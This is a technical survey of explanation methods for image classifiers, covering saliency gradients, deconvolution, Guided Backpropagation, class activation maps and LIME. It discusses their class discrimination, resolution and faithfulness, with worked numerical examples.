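# What makes a good explanation of a deep network's prediction: class discrimination, resolution and faithfulness, from LIME to Grad-CAM

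## Background: image classifiers, heatmaps and three demands on an explanation

An explanation of a machine learning model's prediction is usually an attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to one output of the model. The parts are words in a text, and pixels or patches of pixels in a photograph. A heatmap (or saliency map) shows the scores for a photograph as a second image, with strong colours where the scores are high. Heatmaps for deep neural networks date from about 2013. By then these networks had become very good at naming the object in a photograph, but what they had learned was stored in millions of numbers that nobody could interpret.

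Researchers have mostly wanted three things from a heatmap. It should depend on the class being explained, so that the map for "cat" differs from the map for "dog" (class discrimination). It should show fine detail (resolution). And it should match what the model computes (faithfulness, or fidelity). A heatmap can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### From pixels to class scores

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a heatmap method of the same name, using a photograph of a cat and a dog as an example. The network was VGG-16, which sorts photographs into 1,000 rather narrow classes. The two relevant here are "tiger cat", a striped domestic cat, and "boxer".

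VGG-16 is a convolutional network that takes in the photograph as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Its first layer consists of filters, each a small window of weights. The network slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. This gives a grid of responses, called the filter's feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The feature map of a filter for dark-to-light edges would trace one side of each of the cat's stripes.

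Each response then goes through a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*, write as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$$

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function like this between them, any number of layers that multiply and add would reduce to one weighted sum of the pixels, which is very bad at telling cats from dogs.

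The second layer applies its own filters to the feature maps of the first, and so on through thirteen layers. Every few layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest response in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the width and height of the grid. So the later filters respond to larger and more complicated patterns, such as ears or muzzles, but on a coarser grid. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the grid is only 14 × 14, and each cell corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels, though its value depends on a much wider area.

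Fully connected layers come next. Every unit in them takes in every number from the layer below, and the grid disappears. The last of these layers gives each class a score. The softmax function then turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For the cat and dog image, VGG-16 gave "boxer" a probability of 0.40 and "tiger cat" a smaller one. Methods that use gradients mostly start from the score rather than the probability, because the probability of "tiger cat" can go up when only the score for "boxer" has gone down.

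The gradient of a class score is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope gives the rate at which the score would change if that number alone went up slightly. Write $S_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$ on image $x$, and $x_0$ for the photograph in question. Then for images very close to $x_0$,

$$S_c(x) \approx S_c(x_0) + w \cdot (x - x_0), \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\Big|_{x_0}$$

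If the entry of $w$ for some pixel is 0.02, then brightening that pixel by one unit raises the score by about 0.02. Ayyar and colleagues treat a family of explanation methods as linear approximations of this sort, differing in how they get the weights. The approximation is meant for images very close to the original photograph. Painting out the cat is a large change, so the gradient at the original may be a poor guide to how that would affect the score.

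Computing a gradient takes one backward pass through the network, starting at the class score and multiplying slopes layer by layer. A ReLU's slope is 1 where its input was positive and 0 where it was negative, so the gradient passes only through units that were active. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the network's weights. Gradient-based explanation methods leave the weights unchanged and either continue the pass to the pixels or stop at a chosen layer to get the gradient with respect to its feature maps.

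### One prediction or the whole model

A heatmap of this kind is computed after training, for one photograph and one class. The class need not be the network's top answer, so one can compute the map for "tiger cat" even if the network scores "boxer" higher. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, defines explaining a prediction as presenting text or images that give a qualitative understanding of how the components of an input relate to the prediction.

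Describing a whole model is a different task from explaining one prediction. One method, which Ayyar and colleagues mention, is to run the network on a large set of inputs and fit a decision tree that imitates its answers. Another is to synthesise an image that excites one unit of the network as strongly as possible. Such an image may show what the network responds to in boxers generally, but not what it responded to in this photograph of a boxer. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a part of the input that matters across thousands of pictures may play no role in a particular one. The reverse also happens. Whiskers, for example, might usually count towards "tiger cat" but contribute nothing when the cat has its back to the camera.

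### Class discrimination and resolution

An explanation is class-discriminative if it changes with the class being explained and marks only the evidence for that class. In a photo of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM's heatmap for "tiger cat" covers only the cat, and its heatmap for "boxer" covers only the dog. Guided Backpropagation, an older method that computes a gradient image but drops the negative signals at every layer on the way back, is not class-discriminative. Selvaraju and colleagues found that its images for the two classes were nearly identical, each showing both animals.

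Resolution is the size of the smallest image detail that an explanation can mark separately, and here the ranking of the two methods reverses. Guided Backpropagation scores every pixel and shows fine structure, such as the cat's stripes, clearly. Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from the last feature maps, so the heatmap has the same 14 × 14 grid. Software enlarges the heatmap to the size of the photograph and smooths it, but this adds no detail. The result is a soft blob that shows the cat mattered to the prediction, but not whether its stripes did, even though the stripes are what make it a tiger cat.

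Selvaraju and colleagues set these two criteria for a good visual explanation, but their version of the first is that the explanation should localise the object of the target class. The two versions agree for the cat and dog, but differ when the network's evidence for a class lies somewhere other than on the object.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful as far as it matches what the model computes. Suppose that covering the cat's head with a grey patch sharply lowers the "tiger cat" score, while covering its body hardly changes it. By this test, a heatmap that peaks on the head is faithful. Now suppose that somebody traces the cat by hand, fills in the outline in red and presents the drawing as the heatmap for "tiger cat". The drawing marks only the cat and has excellent resolution, but it is unfaithful. It gives the body as much weight as the head, and it would be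 the same for any network, even one with random weights.

Many people would still find the drawing convincing, which makes it plausible. The usual reference for the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness is Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). It defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. One example in the paper is a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then produces similar ones for a model's decisions. These explanations will tend to be plausible, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful.

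Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier to separate wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. A faithful heatmap for "wolf" therefore marks the snow. A heatmap that marked the muzzle and ears would look much more sensible, but it would misrepresent how the classifier works, and anyone who believed it would expect the classifier to recognise a wolf in a forest without snow.

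This is why Jacovi and Goldberg think that an explanation both plausible and unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue, on the ground that the person who receives an explanation wants to understand the decision and has no wish to be talked into it. One need not go that far to accept a practical consequence. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the parts of the input that an explanation highlights with the parts that human annotators highlighted. On that measure the snow map would do badly, and it would do badly because it is faithful. (It is also perfectly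 easy to understand, so plausibility should not be confused with clarity either.)

Faithfulness is harder to measure. One can print every number in a network, but there is no agreed procedure for calculating from them how much each pixel contributed to the result. The grey patch is a proxy for such a procedure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers also rely on proxies to assess faithfulness in language models, and that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Chen, Subhash and colleagues (2022) found inconsistent terminology, with papers using one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. They treat "faithfulness" and "fidelity" as names for one property, and "fidelity" is much the older word in this field.

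### Fidelity before deep learning

The demand goes back to expert systems, programs that gave advice by applying knowledge that people had written into them. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) worked with one that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. One existing way to make such a program explain itself was to write English text in advance and attach it to each part of the code. But somebody could change the code without changing this "canned text", and the explanation would then no longer match what the program did.

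The other way was to translate the code, and the record of its execution, into English automatically. This kept the explanation faithful to the program, but an example Swartout gave in 1981 shows that such an explanation could still be of little use. The account of how the program allowed for a patient's thyroid condition includes setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and adding the condition to the "reasons of reduction". Three of the four steps it lists are bookkeeping, which Swartout thought more likely to confuse a physician than to enlighten one. The account also omits the medical reason for a lower dose, because the programmer had needed that reason only to write the program and had not put it in the code.

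Ten years later, Moore and Paris (1991) listed nine requirements in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* and put fidelity first. They wrote that an explanation deserves trust only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning, so the facility must build its text from the same knowledge the system uses to solve problems.

Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, disagreed and defended "reconstructive" explanation, in which a separate process finds its own route to the system's conclusion. If the real reasoning is too complicated for the user, the explainer may substitute an easier argument. Wick argued that human experts do something similar. They remember only parts of how they solved a problem and rebuild the rest, and this freedom may be one reason their explanations are so good. Reconstruction is reasonable when the conclusion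 is known to be sound and the user wants to learn why it holds, but it is a bad policy when the user is trying to find out whether the system can be trusted. A reconstructive explainer for the wolf classifier would presumably have cited muzzles instead of the features the classifier used.

Neural networks made the problem worse because they had no readable code to translate. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, called a trained network essentially a "black box" and tried to replace it with rules such as "if three of these four conditions hold, then A". They noted that the rules would sometimes fire when the network did not and fail to fire when it did, and that only an exact copy of the network could rule out such errors. The task was to keep these errors few without rewriting the whole network as rules. Ribeiro and colleagues noted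 the same limit in 2016, observing that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. They therefore required fidelity only near the input being explained.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, describes TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree to imitate a network. TREPAN generates inputs, uses the network as an oracle to label them, and extends the tree first where the expected gain in agreement is largest. The paper measures fidelity as the percentage of test cases on which the tree and the network give the same prediction. Across four problems, trees with at most 15 internal nodes had fidelities ranging from 85.7% on a DNA problem to 95.9% on voting records from the US Congress. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which is the percentage of cases predicted correctly. On heart-disease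 data, the network was right in 84.5% of cases and the tree in 81.8%, but the two agreed in 94.1%, so they must have made many of the same mistakes. Craven's *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996) then made fidelity one of four demands on any such method, along with comprehensibility, scalability to large networks and generality across types of network.

Agreement on answers is a weaker requirement than the match in reasoning that Moore and Paris wanted, and how much weaker depends on the test cases. In the 20 photographs that Ribeiro and colleagues used for training, the pictures with wolves are exactly the pictures with snow. If the classifier got those pictures right, a rule about the animal would agree with it every time and score 100% for fidelity, even if the classifier relied on the snow. Only a picture of a husky in snow, or of a wolf without snow,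 would show which of the two the classifier used.

Trees also suited the problems of the time. Craven and Shavlik used networks with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units and between 13 and 64 input features, each explained in the description of the data. VGG-16 takes in 150,528 numbers per photograph, and the redness of one pixel means nothing by itself. A decision tree that tested single pixels would be unreadable however well it agreed with the network, so a picture was the obvious alternative.

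## 2013–2015: Detailed images that ignored the class, and class maps that lacked detail

### The plain gradient image

The simplest picture of this kind shows the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed such pictures for a network they had trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They treated these gradients as the weights of a linear model that approximates the class score for images close to the photograph, and took the size of each weight as the importance of its pixel.

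The gradient has three numbers per pixel, one for each colour. Simonyan and colleagues ignored their signs and kept the largest:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k \in \{\text{red, green, blue}\}} |w_{ijk}|$$

A pixel with slopes of 0.01, −0.05 and 0.02 gets a score of 0.05, the largest of the three in absolute value. A pixel is bright in the map if a small change to it would move the class score a lot, up or down.

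Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to lie on the object, and entered the method in ImageNet's 2013 localisation challenge. Competitors named five classes for each photograph and drew a box for each class. An answer was correct if one of the five had the right class and a box that sufficiently overlapped the true one. The maps tended to mark only the most distinctive part of an object, so a colour segmentation program filled in the rest. It took the brightest 5% of pixels in the map as samples of the object's colours and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background. The method's error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. That is quite good for a network trained without boxes, although it was partly due to the segmentation program. The same group's 2012 entry, which did learn from boxes, had an error rate of 50.0%.

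Another concern is what the gradient measures. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that it shows which changes would make a photograph look more or less like a car to the network. Most people who ask for an explanation want to know what in the photograph already counts as evidence for a car. The two can differ even in a linear model, where a pixel with a value of 0 adds nothing to the score but appears bright on the map if its weight is large.

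### Deconvolution and the grey square

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, aimed instead to see what single filters in the middle of a network respond to. They ran a photograph through the network, picked one strong response in one feature map, set every other response in that layer to zero, and ran the layers in reverse back to the pixels. They called the reversed network a deconvnet, and the method is usually known as deconvolution.

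The deconvnet reverses a layer in three steps. Pooling kept only the largest response in each block, so the deconvnet first uses a record of where each one came from (Zeiler and Fergus call these records "switches") to put it back there. It then applies a ReLU. Zeiler and Fergus do this because feature maps are never negative, so their reconstructions should not be either. Finally, it applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

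The photographs that most strongly activated one fifth-layer filter seemed to have little in common until the reconstructions highlighted the grass in the background. Images from the first two layers also revealed faults in an existing network design. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first layer's filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and moved them in smaller steps, and the network classified better. Other researchers later turned the reconstruction procedure into a heatmap method by starting it from a class score instead of a filter's response.

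In the same paper, Zeiler and Fergus describe a test that needs no backward pass. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Low values on the resulting map mark the parts the prediction depended on. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest filter in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. An image of what excites the strongest filter is therefore not enough to explain the predicted class.

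An occlusion map is specific to a class, because one can read the probability of any class at each position of the square. It also shows how the network's output changes when part of the photograph is covered, so Selvaraju and colleagues later used occlusion as their reference for faithfulness. But it needs a forward pass for every position, or 196 passes for a 14 × 14 grid, and it can't separate details much smaller than the square.

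### Three rules for one ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues compared deconvolution with the plain gradient layer by layer and found that the two methods differ only at the ReLU. Both use the flipped filters at a convolutional layer, and both send the signal back through a pooling layer to the position of the largest response.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two rules and called the result Guided Backpropagation. They had built a network without pooling layers, and deconvolution no longer gave recognisable images for its higher layers. Samek and colleagues explain that, apart from the output it starts from, deconvolution gets information about the particular image only from the switches, which a network without pooling doesn't have. On such a network, trained to read handwritten digits, the deconvolution heatmap for "3" did not adapt to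 the slant of a particular 3.

Let $y$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the way forward, and $R$ the signal that reaches the same ReLU from above on the way back. The plain gradient passes $R$ on if $y$ is positive, deconvolution passes it on if $R$ itself is positive, and Guided Backpropagation requires both. Otherwise the ReLU passes on zero. For four units the rules work out like this:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
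|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input $y$ | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal from above $R$ | −1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Plain gradient | −1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Deconvolution | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Unit 1 was active, and its signal of −1 means that a stronger response would lower the class score, so it is evidence against the class. Only the plain gradient keeps this signal. Units 2 and 4 were inactive and contributed nothing to the score for this photograph, yet deconvolution passes on their signals of 4 and 2. Guided Backpropagation keeps only unit 3, which was active and had a positive signal.

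Springenberg and colleagues wanted to see what raises a unit's response, so they dropped the signals from neurons that lower it. They also stated that neither deconvolution nor Guided Backpropagation computes a true gradient. The values in a Guided Backpropagation image, unlike those in a plain gradient, therefore do not show how the score would change if a pixel were slightly brighter.

### Why the images are sharp, and the same for cat and dog

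In a plain gradient, the value at each pixel is a sum over many paths through the network, some positive and some negative. Most of it cancels, and what is left varies erratically from one pixel to the next, so the image looks like speckle. Guided Backpropagation removes the negative signals, so much less cancels, and the patterns of the active filters add up. Each filter is active where its pattern resembles the patch of image underneath, so the sum looks like the patch. The cat's stripes come out crisp largely because they are crisp in the photograph. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, later proved a version of this for networks with random weights, and Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extended the proof to related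 methods.

The photograph also determines which units are active, whichever class is being explained. The class affects the calculation only at the top of the network, through the weights that connect the last hidden units to the class's score. Nie and colleagues argue that in the trained VGG-16, running Guided Backpropagation from any unit of the first fully connected layer gives almost the same image. The image for a class is a mixture of these images, and because the method drops negative signals, none of the weights in the mixture is negative.

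Suppose that two units give the images $P + a$ and $P + b$, where $P$ is a drawing of both animals and $a$ and $b$ are small differences. If "tiger cat" mixes them in the ratio 3:1 and "boxer" in the ratio 1:3, then after scaling for display the two heatmaps are

$$P + \tfrac{3}{4}a + \tfrac{1}{4}b \qquad \text{and} \qquad P + \tfrac{1}{4}a + \tfrac{3}{4}b$$

and a viewer sees $P$ both times. With negative weights, $P$ could have cancelled.

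An experiment on deconvolution fits this account. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game, which counts a hit when the brightest point of a heatmap lies on an object of the right class. On a hard set of photographs, in which the object was small and at least one other class was present, an improved version of deconvolution scored 49.4% with GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. Zhang and colleagues then computed a second map for "not this class" and subtracted it from the first to remove whatever the two had in common, which raised the score to 67.7%. So the original maps did contain information about the class, but a pattern shared by every class obscured it.

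People could not tell from the maps which class was being explained. Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs containing objects of exactly two categories, showed 43 online workers a map for one category, and asked which category it was for. The workers were right 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation and 53.33% with deconvolution, compared with 50% for guessing. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) lists six other papers that reported the same insensitivity to class in methods with modified backpropagation rules.

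Selvaraju and colleagues seem to be wrong to include the plain gradient in this criticism. Nie and colleagues found that on VGG-16 the plain gradient changes greatly with the class. Averaged over 10,000 photographs, the distance between its maps for two random classes was much larger than for the other two methods. This is weak evidence on its own, because noise that differs from class to class would also produce distant maps, and the distance was large even when the network had random weights. The pointing game provides better evidence. On the same hard photographs with GoogLeNet, the plain gradient scored 61.4%, well above deconvolution and above the 42.6% from always pointing at the centre. With VGG-16 its lead over deconvolution was smaller, at 56.8% to 52.8%, and on the hard photographs of a larger dataset, COCO, the two were level. The plain gradient therefore responds to the class,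 but its maps are hard to read, and Zhang and colleagues had to blur them slightly to get their best results.

### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, started from the last feature maps instead of the pixels. The fully connected layers discard the maps' spatial layout, so Zhou and colleagues replaced them with global average pooling and a single layer of weights. The pooling reduces each feature map to its average, and the weights turn these averages into class scores.

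Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ in cell $(i,j)$ of a grid with $Z$ cells, and $w^c_k$ the weight of that map for class $c$. The class score is a weighted sum of averages, and one can add up the terms in either order:

$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \underbrace{\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}}_{M_c(i,j)}$$

The inner sum $M_c$ on the right has one value per cell, so it is a heatmap for class $c$. Zhou and colleagues call it a class activation map (CAM).

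For a small example, take a 2 × 2 grid with the cat at the top left and the dog at the bottom right. One filter responds to stripes and another to muzzles:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Their averages are 1 and 2. If "tiger cat" has the weights 3 and −1, its score is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. If "boxer" has −1 and 2, its score is −1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 3. The two maps are

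$$M_{\text{tiger cat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 0 \\ 0 & -8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{boxer}} = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 0 \\ 0 & 16 \end{pmatrix}$$

and their averages are 1 and 3 again. The feature maps are the same for both classes, but the weights have signs, and CAM keeps them. In a real case from the paper, a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marks the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat part below.

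CAM's heatmap accounts exactly for the part of the network above the last feature maps, because its values average to the class score. It does not account for the layers below. CAM assigns each cell's value to the pixels underneath it, although the cell responds to a much wider area of the image.

### What CAM cost

A CAM heatmap can only be as detailed as the network's last feature maps. GoogLeNet already ended in global average pooling, so CAM works on it unmodified, but the grid is only 7 × 7 cells. Zhou and colleagues removed its last layers to get a 14 × 14 grid, and did the same with VGG-16. The grid for AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, was 13 × 13. All of these grids are too coarse to show details such as a cat's stripes.

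The other drawback was having to rebuild the networks. Zhou and colleagues added a new convolutional layer, the pooling step and a new output layer to each shortened network, then trained it further on 1.3 million photographs. All three networks became worse at classification as a result. The next table shows that loss alongside the results on ImageNet's localisation task, for which they drew a box around the largest connected area of the map with values above 20% of its maximum. All figures are percentage error rates, based on the network's top answer for classification and its top five for localisation.

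| Network | Classification, original | Classification, rebuilt | Localisation, plain gradient | Localisation, CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 31.9 | 35.0 | 50.55 | 43.00 |
| VGG-16 | 31.2 | 33.4 | 51.46 | 45.14 |
| AlexNet | 42.6 | 51.1 | 52.64 | 52.16 |

CAM clearly beat the plain gradient on GoogLeNet and VGG-16. On AlexNet it gained almost nothing, probably because the task also requires the right class and the rebuilt AlexNet classified images much less accurately than the original. Adding two convolutional layers brought AlexNet's classification error back to 44.9% and its localisation error down to 49.53%. On the challenge's test photographs, the rebuilt GoogLeNet had a localisation error of 42.9%, or 37.1% with a more elaborate way of choosing boxes. This was surprisingly close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained on boxes, given that CAM used none in training, but a GoogLeNet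 trained on boxes had an error of 26.7%.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they ran CAM on the unmodified GoogLeNet and supplied the correct class to exclude classification errors. CAM's boxes were wrong for 48.1% of photographs, and the plain gradient's for 41.6%. The unmodified network's coarse 7 × 7 grid is the likely reason. In Zhou and colleagues' own results, the rebuilt GoogLeNet, which produces a finer map, localised better than the unmodified one (43.00% error against 49.34%) but classified worse.

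Rebuilding the network also changes what the heatmap explains. Someone who wants to know why VGG-16 classified an image as "boxer" gets a map of how a different network, with different weights and somewhat different predictions, computes its score for "boxer". Even if the map is perfectly faithful to the rebuilt network, it may be wrong about the original.

### Faithfulness at the end of 2015

By the end of 2015, the available methods could produce either an image for "tiger cat" that showed the stripes but also the dog, or a map that covered only the cat but showed no stripes. Researchers mostly judged whether either was faithful by looking at it. Springenberg and colleagues supported Guided Backpropagation with pictures that were visibly sharper than those from deconvolution. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls this reliance on visual inspection a major limitation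 of the whole approach, since the people who interpret the images have usually developed the method themselves. Sharpness is a particularly poor guide to faithfulness because a method can produce sharp images by copying edges from the photograph.

The localisation scores measure whether a map finds the object, so a faithful map for the wolf classifier that relied on snow would score badly. Zeiler and Fergus checked some of their images against the network by placing the grey square over the structure an image showed and confirming that the filter's response fell. This supported their images of single filters, but the heatmaps for whole classes had no comparable check.

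Samek and colleagues wrote in September 2015 that "an objective quality measure is missing" and proposed one. They divided a photograph into squares of 9 × 9 pixels, ranked the squares by a heatmap, and replaced them with random colours, starting with the highest-ranked. The faster the class score falls, the better the heatmap identifies what the network used. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) describes a forerunner, called pixel flipping, for handwritten digits. Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares, about 16% of the image, in 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels, performed best on this test. Bach, one of that method's inventors, also co-wrote the paper proposing the test.

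Deconvolution came second and the plain gradient last. On one collection, the plain gradient did worse than removing squares in random order. This ranking reverses the one from the pointing game on GoogLeNet. The tests used different networks, but they could disagree even on the same one, because a map's brightest point can fall on the right animal while the map ranks the rest of the photograph badly.

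## 2016: LIME and the demand for local fidelity

The test that Samek and colleagues proposed in 2015 measures the faithfulness of a heatmap after some method has produced it. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) optimizes for faithfulness while producing the explanation. It hides random parts of an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple surrogate model to the results. The surrogate's weights are the explanation, and LIME chooses them to match the model's outputs as closely as a simple model can.

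### Four characteristics of an explanation method

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations to be interpretable and locally faithful. They also wanted the method to be model-agnostic and to offer a global perspective on the model.

Interpretability depends on the reader. Even a linear model, which has one weight per feature, can be hard to interpret, because nobody can take in a thousand weights at once. The features may also mean nothing to a person. Many text classifiers turn each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and a weight for the 57th number would explain nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore let the explanation use different variables from those the model uses, such as whether a word is present.

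Local fidelity means that the explanation matches the model's behaviour near the input. An explanation that was faithful everywhere would also be locally faithful, but Ribeiro and colleagues saw no reliable way to find one that people could still read when the model is complex. For example, the word "not" helps to make "not bad" positive and "not good" negative, so a surrogate with a single weight for "not" can't be right about all sentences. It has a better chance if it only has to cover sentences much like "This is not bad." The drawback, as *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) acknowledges, is that the explanations of two predictions may be inconsistent with each other.

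LIME is model-agnostic, meaning that it uses only a model's inputs and outputs. It therefore works on a neural network, a random forest or a type of model not yet invented, whereas CAM needs a network that ends in global average pooling. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that people can also use LIME to compare two very different models, because the explanations have the same form. They conceded that a black box may be unacceptable where law or ethics requires an exact explanation.

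Accuracy on test data can mislead, so LIME also gives a global view of the model. It does this by choosing a few predictions whose explanations together represent the model.

### Trading fidelity against simplicity

Let $f$ be the model, with $f(x)$ the probability it gives to one class for the input $x$. Let $G$ be a family of simple models, such as linear models or decision trees. LIME's explanation of $x$ is the member $g$ of this family that minimises a sum of two terms:

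$$\underbrace{\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x)}_{\text{unfaithfulness}} \; + \; \underbrace{\Omega(g)}_{\text{complexity}}$$

The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures unfaithfulness, which is how far the outputs of $g$ are from those of $f$. The function $\pi_x$ makes errors count more on inputs close to $x$. The term $\Omega$ measures complexity, for example the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. A more complicated surrogate is better only if it reduces $\mathcal{L}$ by more than it adds to $\Omega$.

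In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues restricted this general form to linear models and set $\Omega$ to zero for up to $K$ non-zero weights and to infinity for more. As Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* points out, the program therefore only minimises unfaithfulness instead of balancing the two terms, and the user fixes the complexity in advance by choosing $K$. A larger $K$ allows a longer explanation, which can be more faithful.

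### The algorithm

LIME explains one class for one input in six steps:

1. It divides the input into units that a person can recognise. In a text these are words. In a photograph they are superpixels, which a standard segmentation program finds. A list $z'$ of ones and zeros records which units are present in a given version of the input.
2. It creates altered versions of the input. For each one, it draws at random how many units to keep and which ones. It deletes the other words, or paints the other superpixels grey.
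3. It runs the model on each altered version $z$ and records the probability $f(z)$.
4. It gives each version the weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance from the original. The weight is 1 at the original, 0.37 at a distance of $\sigma$ and 0.02 at a distance of $2\sigma$.
5. It selects $K$ units with Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Under a heavy penalty every weight is zero. As the penalty decreases, units enter the model one after another, and LIME stops when there are $K$.
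6. It fits new weights for these $K$ units by least squares, because the penalty has shrunk the ones from Lasso.

The quantity that the last step minimises is

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Lasso is a shortcut for selecting superpixels, because with 100 superpixels and $K = 10$ there are about 17 trillion possible selections, far too many to try.

In a text example from Molnar's chapter, a decision tree gave the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 0.99 probability of being spam. In the altered versions the chapter lists, the probability stays at 0.99 when "channel!" is present and falls to 0.17 when it is missing. LIME gives "channel!" a large positive weight and gives "visit" and the smiley a weight of zero. For the harmless comment "PSY is a good guy", the predicted class stays the same whichever word LIME removes,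 and every word gets a weight of zero.

The software that Ribeiro released differs from the paper in several details. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe its default settings for photographs. The software creates 1,000 altered versions, keeping each superpixel with probability one half and filling removed ones with their own average colour instead of grey. It measures distance by the angle between the two lists of ones and zeros (cosine distance), with a width of 0.25. It fits the weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a mild penalty on large weights.

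These settings make the vicinity of a photograph quite large. If a photograph has 100 superpixels and each has a 50% chance of being painted over, nearly every altered version lacks between 35 and 65 of them. A version that lacks exactly half gets a weight of about 0.5, so it still affects the fit considerably. "Local" fidelity in the released program therefore means fidelity on photographs with about half of their superpixels painted over.

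### An example with two superpixels

Suppose a photograph has two superpixels, one with a cat's head and one with its body. The model gives "tiger cat" a probability of 0.9 if at least one is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Showing or hiding each superpixel gives four versions of the photograph, which for now all count equally.

| Head | Body | Model's output | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
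| visible | visible | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| visible | hidden | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| hidden | visible | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| hidden | hidden | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The model's output averages 0.9 with the head visible and 0.5 with the head hidden, so the head gets a weight of 0.4. By symmetry the body gets 0.4 too. An intercept of 0.3 makes the surrogate's average equal to the model's, which is 0.7:

$$g(z') = 0.3 + 0.4\,z'_{\text{head}} + 0.4\,z'_{\text{body}}$$

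Garreau and Mardaoui showed that with many samples that all count equally, LIME's weight for a superpixel is twice the difference between the average output when that superpixel is visible and the overall average. Here that is 2 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.4 again.

The surrogate is off by 0.2 in every row, so its squared errors add up to 0.16. The squared deviations of the model's outputs from their average add up to 0.48. The surrogate therefore explains $1 - 0.16/0.48$, or two thirds, of the variance. With $K = 1$, LIME would keep only one patch and explain one third. No choice of $K$ explains more than two thirds, since there are only two patches.

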